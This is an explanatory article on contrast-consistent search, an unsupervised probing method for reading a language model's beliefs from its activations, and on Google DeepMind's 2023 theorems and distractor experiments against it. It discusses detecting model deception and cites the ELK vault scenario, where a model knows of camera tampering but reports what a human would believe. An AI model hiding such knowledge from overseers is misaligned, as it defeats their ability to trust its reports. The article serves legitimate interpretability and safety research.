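# Google DeepMind's 2023 critique of contrast-consistent search and unsupervised knowledge discovery

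## What contrast-consistent search does and why it raised hopes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for working out which statements a language model treats as true. It uses the model's internal activations instead of its written answers, and it doesn't need examples labelled with the correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had set out to use CCS themselves, published proofs and experiments against it. They argued that CCS finds whatever property of the text is most prominent inside the model, which may not be what the model knows.

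The method addresses a problem with how language models are trained. Developers first train a model to imitate human-written text, which contains people's misconceptions, so a good imitator reproduces them. Later training often rewards the answers that human raters like, and a rater who cannot check an answer may reward a convincing falsehood. Burns and colleagues attributed this problem to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they doubted that larger models alone would fix it. They therefore wanted another way to access a model's knowledge, meaning the real-world information that training has stored in its weights (its adjustable numbers), whatever the model outputs.

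### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had named the general problem a year before CCS appeared. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible course of action, and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to a person. Footage can look good because the diamond is safe or because a thief has tampered with the camera. A model that correctly predicts the doctored footage must in some sense have registered the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report it.

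Training the model to answer questions about easy cases, where people know what happened, might not make it honest about hard ones, because two very different mechanisms would pass that training. A "direct translator" converts the model's own understanding of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly, and where a human labeller makes a mistake, the simulator fits the training data better. Their answers differ when the tampering fools the person, which is the case the vault's builders care about.

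Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution for the worst case, so they counted a proposal as failed once anyone described a plausible model on which it would produce the human simulator. They feared that a method good enough for human-level systems could break down soon after systems passed that level, with little warning. They had already considered consistency checks by this standard, and suspected that a bad reporter could learn to give answers that merely look consistent, though they called their own argument "very far from watertight". Average-case ELK is an easier goal, because a method only has to work on the models people actually train and can rely on regularities that happen to hold in them. Burns and colleagues worked on this empirical version of the problem.

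### The method on one question

CCS starts by writing out a yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer attached. For "Are cats mammals?", this gives the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). One of the two texts is true, but CCS is not given a label showing which.

The model then processes each text, and the researcher, without changing the model, records its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing the text. By default, Burns and colleagues used the list from the model's last layer for the last token (a word or piece of a word). This gives one list per text, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

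These lists differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of any use. A detector for the final word would meet every demand that the training makes further on, and would answer "Yes" to all questions. So CCS gathers many questions, averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts ($\mu^+$) and of all the "No" texts ($\mu^-$), and subtracts each average from its own half:

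$$\tilde{\phi}(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

After this normalisation, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts no longer form separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the numbers, which mattered less.

Next comes the probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. It takes a weighted sum and squeezes it to a value between 0 and 1, which one reads as the probability that the text is true:

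$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. An ordinary probe gets its loss from labelled answers. CCS is unsupervised, meaning that it has no labels, and it falls back on a property that truth must have. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one, a requirement known as negation consistency. The first part of the loss penalises departures from it:

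$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text about cats and 0.2 to the "No" text. The penalty is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. A lazy probe could do better still by giving 0.5 to everything, so a second part rewards confidence:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The lazy probe now pays 0.25 on every pair, while the cat pair pays $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Confidence alone would not do either, since a probe could satisfy it by giving 0 to every text, but then the consistency penalty would rise to 1. The full loss adds the two parts and averages over all $n$ questions:

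$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(L_{\text{consistency}}(q_i) + L_{\text{confidence}}(q_i)\bigr)$$

Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, the trained probe combines its two outputs:

$$\tilde{p}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\bigr)$$

For the cats this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85$. That is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

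The answer is "Yes" only if high numbers mean "true", and the loss doesn't determine whether they do. If the two outputs are swapped, so that the "Yes" text gets 0.2 and the "No" text 0.9, the loss is still 0.05 but the prediction drops from 0.85 to 0.15. Burns and colleagues described a way to fix the direction without labels, at least in principle. If two statements fall into opposite clusters, exactly one of them is true, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and the cluster it falls into is the false one. In their evaluation, they instead scored each test set in both directions and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers, though only for a single two-way choice, and it guarantees CCS at least 50% accuracy on any test set, a guarantee that the prompting methods they compared it with didn't have.

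### What the 2022 tests found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The datasets covered film and product reviews, news topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading questions and everyday common sense. They turned each task into a choice between two answers and balanced the answers so that random guessing would score about 50%. They worded each task in nine different prompts on average.

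They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question without worked examples and taking the answer the model gives a higher probability. The calibrated version shifts the threshold so that both answers come up equally often. They used a supervised probe, trained on the same activations with the correct answers supplied, as a ceiling.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
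|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The main result was that CCS, which doesn't use the model's answers, beat calibrated prompting by four points. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

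The lead varies by model, though. T5 accounts for more than half of it, and the lead averages just under two points over the other four models. GPT-J is the only one of the six built purely to continue text from left to right, as chatbots do. CCS got 61.7% on it, which is better than prompting but not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would stay accurate when the model's answers got worse. They put seven absurd exchanges before each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, American life expectancy is ten years), hoping the model would go on giving false answers. This barely affected most of the models. On UnifiedQA, however, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

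Burns and colleagues offered this result as a first proof of concept, but it does not clearly show that the model "knows better" than it answers. They reported in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the misleading prefix may have hurt the model merely by being odd text. The robustness also depended on which activations they used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. With activations from the decoder, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as steeply as that of prompting.

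Other results suggested more clearly that CCS was finding something beyond the model's answers. On Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa that had only learned to fill in blanked-out words, and arranged the text so that its output at the final position should carry little information. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a prompting method adapted to the same set-up. Probes also worked across tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, which should not happen if they detected only some quirk of product reviews. Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to train a usable probe, and principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the direction of greatest variation, did nearly as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues took both as signs that truth is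 a salient feature, meaning that it stands out in the activations.

### Burns's case for unsupervised methods

These accuracies would matter little if the method worked only on questions that people can already answer. In a companion essay about the paper's place in a broader plan for alignment, Burns (2022) argues that the method might go further. Human feedback stops working once a model makes claims that no person can assess. A method without human labels does not have this limit, because it handles questions that people can answer in the same way as questions they cannot. Its success on the first kind is therefore some evidence that it would work on the second.

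Burns's case for why such a method might find truth started from the observation that networks learn features (properties of their input that the activations encode) when those features help with the task. Knowing whether a text is true helps to predict how it continues, since true sentences tend to appear near other true sentences. Many features, such as sentiment, also seem to lie along simple directions in the activations. Truth also has a logical structure that few other features share. Changing the answer from "Yes" to "No" flips whether the text is true, but not whether it is about sport.

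Other features are also consistent under negation, such as "what a human would say" and "what Alice believes". Burns granted that CCS as published might well find one of these truth-like features instead of a future model's own belief. He replied that there should not be many of them, though others disputed this. On a random question, it may help a model to represent whether the answer is true and whether people think it is true, but it would rarely help to represent what Bill Gates in particular would think, unless the prompt required it. One could then search for all the truth-like features by finding one with a low loss, then another that does not correlate with the first, and so on. If the model's belief is among them, picking it out takes only a little more information. Burns guessed one to three bits, which means two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates,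 would make little difference.

Burns sketched a way to get those last bits without labels, an idea he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. On questions that only a superhuman model could answer, the "what a human would say" feature should stay near 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident, whether true or false. This works if people know the limits of their knowledge, but in the vault example the person watching the doctored footage is confident that the diamond is there.

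Burns acknowledged that the experiments left much of this open. They did not show that models of the time had beliefs in any meaningful sense, or that anyone could tell a model's belief from what a human would say. He guessed that those models represented only what a human would say. He had not tested CCS on superhuman knowledge or on models that actively deceive. The method still sometimes did no better than chance, and it seemed less reliable on models like GPT-J, for reasons he did not understand. According to the paper, CCS also needs a model that can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it, and nobody knew when that condition held.

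Paul Christiano, first author on the ELK report, replied under the essay that he mostly agreed, but he thought how simply a model represents truth mattered more than the choice between supervised and unsupervised methods. He argued that if truth lies along a single direction, then answering honestly is simpler than almost any way of cheating, and a supervised method that favours simple probes should also find that direction. He gave this better than even odds, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave his own version of the hypothesis a 75 to 80% chance, counting cases where a change of prompt or training would make it true.

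They disagreed more about how to interpret the results. Christiano was not surprised that CCS could compete with prompting, since a model about to give an answer presumably has a clean internal feature close to that answer. He cared about how far CCS beat prompting, and estimated that it closed about half of the gap between prompting and the supervised probe. In the published averages it closed less, about 40% of the gap from plain prompting and a quarter of the gap from calibrated prompting. Burns replied that he would have expected to need labels even to find a feature close to the model's answer.

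### Why DeepMind wanted to use it

CCS caught on quickly. When the critics' post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one commenter recalled dozens of people who had wanted to start working in this direction. Farquhar and colleagues had been enthusiasts too. They especially liked that CCS needs no labels, because anyone who tries to label what a model knows will easily confuse it with what they themselves know or what they suppose the model knows. They later added that one can probably use labels in many average-case settings, so doing without them appealed most where the stakes are highest. Varma gave a related reason in a talk on *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. As systems get stronger, people can more easily measure how well a system does a task than find out why it does it that way, and there are no training labels for the reasons.

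The team wanted to use CCS to detect deception. CCS would identify the model's knowledge, and the detector would flag any output that contradicted it. They spent a lot of time trying to make CCS work well enough for this. The detector would be unreliable if the probe found some other truth-like feature instead. For example, a probe that tracked what most people believe could score just as well on film reviews and reading questions, but it would miss any falsehood in the model's output that most people already believed.

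## Why the training objective does not single out knowledge

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features inside a language model are consistent in the way that truth is. If so, a probe with a low loss has probably found the model's knowledge or one of a few other features. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues disputed that inference by proving that the loss by itself favours no set of answers over any other.

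### Two theorems about the loss

Theorem 1 starts from any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant. Write $h(q) = 1$ if question $q$ has the property and $h(q) = 0$ if it does not. For every such property there is a probe that has zero loss and gives $h(q)$ as its answer:

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The proof consists of putting these values into the loss:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl(h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\bigr)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

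The second term is zero because $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two values in the brackets is always 0. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(h(q) + h(q)\bigr) = h(q)$.

Suppose the property is having an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and answers "Yes". "Are ants mammals?" also has 14 letters, so the probe wrongly answers "Yes" again, with the same perfect score. Filan (2024), who interviewed Varma for a podcast, suggested another example, in which the probe answers the question about cats according to whether Tony Abbott is the prime minister of Australia. A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss can only approach zero, but this is also true of a probe that reports the truth.

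Theorem 2 covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. For any probe and any list of desired answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. This second probe keeps the original's outputs on questions where the original already gives the desired answer, and replaces each output $p$ with $1 - p$ on the rest.

The pair from the previous section, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, shows what a flip does:

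| | Original probe | Flipped probe |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the "Yes" text | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output for the "No" text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Consistency loss | $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ | $(0.1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.01$ |
| Confidence loss, symmetric version | $0.1^2 = 0.01$ | $0.1^2 = 0.01$ |
| Confidence loss, original version | $0.2^2 = 0.04$ | $0.1^2 = 0.01$ |
| Averaged prediction | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Answer | Yes | No |

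Flipping both outputs turns an excess of 0.1 over one into a shortfall of 0.1, and squaring removes the difference. The original confidence loss does change, because it looks only at the smaller output and so rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version, both in the proof and in their experiments:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-),\, 1 - p(x^+),\, 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$$

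Flipping only reorders the four numbers in the brackets, so the minimum stays the same. The symmetric loss also removes an unintended downward bias. If a probe must give the same output $k$ for every text, the original loss is $k^2 + (2k - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $k = 0.4$. The symmetric loss is lowest at both 0.4 and 0.6.

The theorem does not depend on this correction. Swapping the two outputs of a pair reverses the answer without changing the original loss, as in the cats example. Swapping them only on selected questions can therefore produce any list of answers. For 20 questions, there are just over a million possible lists, all with the same loss.

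### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show that certain probes exist. They do not show that a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, can express them, or that training would find them. A weighted sum can fit almost any list of answers when there are fewer texts than numbers in each text's activations, but not when there are many more texts. For a linear probe to track the number of letters in new questions, the activations would have to encode that number in combination with whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No".

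Farquhar and colleagues conceded this gap but thought that the burden of proof lay with those who claim that CCS finds knowledge. Nobody had shown, conceptually or mathematically, why linear probes should find knowledge and not many other things as well. If CCS does find knowledge, they argued, it does so because of inductive biases, the factors that lead training to one solution among many that score equally well. These biases may depend on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model, and there is no robust argument linking any of them to knowledge.

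Ordinary training with labels also allows many solutions, but it penalises wrong answers to the training questions. The CCS loss does not, so a low loss is not by itself evidence of knowledge. But Burns and colleagues' claim was about the features that a language model actually has, and the number of letters in a question is probably not a prominent one. The theorems do not refute this claim, but it remains a guess that only experiments can settle.

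Filan argued, much as Burns did, that most of what a sentence conveys is its meaning, and that it is useful for a model to represent whether the sentence is true. Varma agreed that for simple statements, truth might well be the most prominent feature a probe could find. He was much less sure about text in which the model also has to represent what various people believe. He thought that, given the theorems, what a probe finds depends entirely on "what is simple to extract", which has to be checked for each model.

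### Low loss without accuracy, and accuracy without low loss

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave the clearest case of a low loss without knowledge in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They ran CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b with plainer contrast pairs than Burns and colleagues had used. Each pair was a short factual sentence and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes had very low loss, but their accuracy was hardly better than chance.

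| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

For comparison, a probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2. Only about half of the plain sentences were true, so the averages for the first two layers show that those probes had learned to detect the word "not". The probe in the third layer learned something else that was equally useless.

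Normalisation was supposed to prevent this, but it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it. However, the probes behind these figures were small neural networks. The trick should have been harder for a linear probe to learn, because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, and subtracting the averages forces that sum to have the same average on both halves of the pairs (before it is converted into a probability). Levinstein and Herrmann did report similar outcomes across the variants they tried, and they allowed that a cleverer normalisation might work better.

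It is less clear that the model had knowledge that CCS missed. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with labels on the same model, LLaMA 30b. These probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain versions of those facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60%. Perhaps the model had no simple representation of truth that also applied to negated statements, in which case no probe of this kind could have succeeded. The experiment still shows that a CCS probe can reach a very low loss without finding anything of interest.

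Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that further coherence requirements would help. In one of their examples, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also sum to one, as they would for any property in place of "commonly believed". However, a probe that measured whether each text was true and commonly believed would give low values to both halves of a pair whenever the truth was unpopular, which would increase the consistency loss. To avoid this, the probe would have to apply the opposite rule to negated sentences, as the probe in Theorem 1 does. Levinstein and Herrmann's simpler example, "most people believe this", needs no separate rule for negated sentences on questions where most people have a view.

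They also pointed out that the loss pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1, however unsure the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation are perfectly consistent but incur a confidence penalty of 0.16. Changing them to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the penalty to 0.0001. At best, then, the probe shows which statements the model accepts, but not how firmly it accepts them.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, found the opposite mismatch in March 2023. He reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The CCS probes were often accurate, but they had overfitted their training questions, and their loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, worse than the constant guess. On these, they were often badly wrong about one text of a pair and right about the other, but averaging the two still gave the correct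 answer. Their accuracy therefore did not come from behaving like consistent probabilities.

Roger also scored untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%, partly because the scoring method counts whichever direction is more accurate. This makes 50% the wrong baseline for CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues later used random probes as a baseline instead. Collin Burns accepted the point but noted that going from 75% to 95% cuts the error rate to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

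Roger then trained a series of CCS probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that none could reuse the directions already found. Twenty in a row were nearly as accurate as the first. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that picking out the model's beliefs could take at least 20 bits, far more than Burns had guessed.

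Burns disagreed, arguing that many different planes can lie between two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the twenty probes might all be giving roughly the same answers. This argument seems right, though limited, and it distinguishes Roger's probes from those in Theorem 2, which give different answers by construction. Roger also found that removing the single direction from the average false text to the average true one reduced every linear probe's accuracy to about 50%, which suggested to Burns that there was only one truth-like feature. But a commenter got the same effect from made-up data with two independent informative directions, so it may result from geometry and provide little evidence about language models.

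CCS did not find that single direction either. Varma told Filan that he attributed this to local minima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. If there are many of them, the probe CCS finds depends on its random starting point.

### How much the consistency loss adds

In May 2023, the researcher Scott Emmons argued that methods without the CCS loss had not done clearly worse than CCS in the published results, as they should have if consistency were what led CCS to knowledge. Burns and colleagues had tested two such methods on the same contrast pairs. For each pair, both methods subtract the normalised activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text. One then applies PCA to these differences and splits them at zero. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

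Emmons reported average accuracies of 71.2% for CCS, 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the clump search, so the simpler methods were about 97% and 98% as accurate as CCS. These ratios slightly overstate how close the methods are, since guessing already gets 50%. In a revised version of the paper, PCA reaches 70.1% and the clump search 70.2%, which means PCA keeps about 95% of CCS's advantage over guessing. The results also vary by model. PCA was 3.6 points better than CCS on RoBERTa and about three points worse on T5 and UnifiedQA. Emmons suspected that even the remaining average gap might come from the adjustable constant $b$, which CCS has and the other two methods lack.

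Farquhar and colleagues found much the same on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means (which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters) did as well as CCS or better overall across the layers they tried, and their results varied less between runs. CCS looked unstable partly because Farquhar and colleagues showed all 50 random starts, while Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

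They also counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer to the same question. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 68% of questions: 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. In every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. This is weak evidence on its own, because any two decent methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions. It is stronger when combined with the near-equal accuracies of CCS and PCA.

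Farquhar and colleagues described PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, which goes too far. Emmons, crediting the researcher Nora Belrose, showed that PCA rewards something similar without being designed to. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be a probe's weighted sums for the two texts of a pair. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

$$\text{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = E[(s^+)^2] + E[(s^-)^2] - 2E[s^+ s^-]$$

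where $E$ stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms grow as the scores move away from zero, much as the confidence loss demands. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, as consistency demands. PCA and CCS therefore look for similar things. But PCA gets there with no notion of probability or truth, just by looking for large differences within the pairs. Any property will do if it makes the two texts of a pair differ strongly enough, which is how the nonsense words "banana" and "shed" could later mislead both methods.

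Unsupervised methods can also fail when a model encodes the answer but not prominently. Farquhar and colleagues found that all the unsupervised methods stayed near chance with T5 on a task about the topics of encyclopaedia entries, while a supervised probe could solve it.

These criticisms count less against contrast pairs than against the loss. Emmons thought the pairs accounted for almost all of the method's performance and that researchers had given them too little credit. He suggested that anyone building on CCS should start with PCA on the differences within pairs and look at several directions instead of one. Farquhar and colleagues also thought contrast pairs might remain useful for studying what a model represents, even if the most prominent difference within the pairs is unrelated to knowledge.

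## What the probes found when the prompts were changed

The theorems did not show whether training on a real model would ever produce a probe that tracks an irrelevant property. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* tested this, mostly by adding a distractor to the prompts and checking whether the probes detected it instead of the correct answer.

The experiments covered three models: Chinchilla, T5-11B (which Burns and colleagues had also tested) and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions). The main datasets were IMDb (whether a film review is positive), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (which of two topics an encyclopaedia entry is about). In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS, PCA and k-means on a default prompt and an altered one, with 50 random seeds. They used supervised probes as a ceiling for accuracy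 and untrained random probes as a floor, but they scored the supervised probes on the same questions used to train them, so the ceiling may be too high.

### Random words

In the default IMDb prompt, each review was followed by "the sentiment of this example is positive" in one text of the pair and "the sentiment of this example is negative" in the other. The altered prompt added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

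On Chinchilla with the default prompt, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately. With the altered prompt, their accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, and many CCS runs did so perfectly. Other CCS runs tracked neither the word nor the sentiment. Varma told Filan that the team had looked at how these probes sorted the examples but struggled to explain it.

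Choosing the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues had done, would probably have made the results worse. Varma recalled that the probes with lower loss were the ones that had found the distractor.

He thought the nonsense words were so prominent because Chinchilla was a fairly weak model with no training to follow instructions. A random word in ordinary internet text may be followed by more strange text, so the word matters for predicting what comes next. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, so this result is close to what it is designed to produce. The same result from CCS is more informative, because its loss was supposed to favour truth.

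### Alice's opinions

The second experiment used a more natural distractor, since real datasets rarely contain stray nonsense words. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Next came the question "What do you think?", and the prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

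On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups, and the result was similar at other layers.

The probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues noted that a probe could get the same score by checking whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched. Varma suggested to Filan that, because the prompt encourages the model to agree with Alice, the probe may just have learned which word the model would write next. Either way, CCS failed to recover the truth when the model's output was misleading, which its supporters had hoped it would do. But the experiment does not show that language models contain many belief-like features.

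In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt showed her answering three questions about the topics of short texts, followed by a new question. In the default version she answered all three correctly. In the altered version she answered correctly about an album but mislabelled two companies, with the explanation that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company". Half of the test questions were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which direction of a probe meant "true".

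With the altered prompt, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while CCS still did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means lost little accuracy and mostly still gave the correct answer. However, a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for companies and other topics, which Farquhar and colleagues took as a sign that these methods were vulnerable too.

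The wording of this prompt is also a problem. The last line is 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. Since the prompt states that she will avoid "Company" again, the line that accurately reports what she says is the one with the wrong topic. A probe that correctly classified the whole line as true or false would therefore also give Alice's answer.

### Three ordinary prompts

The fourth experiment had no planted distractor. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from language models. The default prompt gave only a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally and not to fall for common myths. The "professor" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions. The added text came from the TruthfulQA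 paper, which reported that it improved models' written answers.

On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt also helped, so the improvement did not depend on mentioning a professor. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a method for detecting knowledge should not be sensitive to such instructions.

That argument is inconclusive, because the instructions may change what the model computes. Burns and colleagues had already written that CCS needs a model that assesses the truth of a text while processing it, and a warning about myths might make the model more likely to do so. Researchers can compare the prompts on TruthfulQA because its answers are known. But CCS was meant for cases where nobody knows the answers, and its users then have no obvious way to tell which prompt reveals the model's knowledge.

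### Where the effect was weak or absent

The results on the two smaller models were more mixed:

| Experiment | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Similar to Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, but less accurate; near chance on DBpedia | Often the correct answer; some CCS runs found the distractor |
| Alice's stated opinion | Mostly Alice's opinion after one mention | Mostly Alice's opinion after five mentions; CCS runs more divided |
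| Alice's implied opinion | Mostly whether the topic was a company, with either prompt | Correct answer on companies and other topics |
| TruthfulQA prompts | Mostly near chance | Less systematic differences; k-means did best with the professor prompt |

T5-FLAN-XXL was the hardest model to distract. A single statement of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but for T5-FLAN-XXL Farquhar and colleagues had to add lines such as "She says it's clearly positive". They suspected that the model's instruction training was the reason, which matters because chatbots usually have such training. They thought repetition might also make the implied opinion an effective distraction for this model, but did not test it.

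DBpedia was an exception even on Chinchilla. When the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed" to its prompts, the direction of greatest variation still separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and the random word accounted for the second-greatest variation. PCA and k-means therefore did well, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. This fits the claim that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, but that feature is not always an irrelevant one.

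Another experiment failed altogether. In their post on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar and colleagues described a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped to show that CCS would pick up the mistaken beliefs of people with that stance. Instead they got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They gave five possible reasons:

- Their hypothesis was wrong.
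- Chinchilla, a model from March 2022, was not powerful enough to pick up the pattern (moderately likely).
- Their code had a bug (moderately likely).
- The probes had not found any robust direction (likely).
- The probes did not carry over from the training data to the data used to interpret them. This definitely happened and may explain the whole result.

After the experiment, most of the researchers still gave the hypothesis a 90 to 95% chance of being correct, and one gave it 75%, but they were less confident than before. That is a lot of confidence after a failed test, though the test had too many faults to count strongly against the hypothesis. The experiment was their most direct attempt to find other people's beliefs in ordinary statements. Without it, their evidence that CCS finds such beliefs comes from the two Alice experiments, both of which have other explanations.

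Farquhar and colleagues granted that nobody would deliberately put random words into text they wanted to check for deception. They were more worried about patterns that nobody notices, such as some questions starting with "What" and the rest with "Why". In 2026, researchers tested naturally occurring distractors (see the next section).

### How a probe can detect "banana"

Sam Marks, a researcher who had studied how language models represent truth, replied under the post that the banana result seemed impossible. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both the same output. If both outputs are 1, the consistency loss is $(1 - (1 - 1))^2 = 1$. If both are 0, it is $(0 - (1 - 0))^2 = 1$. A loss of 1 is five times that of a probe that always outputs 0.4, so CCS should never learn such a "Banana" probe.

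Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe learns something slightly different, namely "ends in Banana" XOR "gives the negative answer". XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of the two properties holds:

| End of the text | "Banana"? | Negative answer? | Probe output (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
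| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe outputs 1 and 0 for a "Banana" review, and 0 and 1 for a "Shed" review. Both pairs sum to one, so the loss is zero. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + (1 - 0)) = 1$ for every "Banana" review and $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + (1 - 1)) = 0$ for every "Shed" review, so the probe's final answer depends only on the random word, as in Theorem 1.

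Normalisation does not prevent this. It removes only features whose average differs between the "positive" and the "negative" texts, such as the answer word itself. The XOR is 1 for half the texts in each group, so its average is the same in both and its differences within each group remain.

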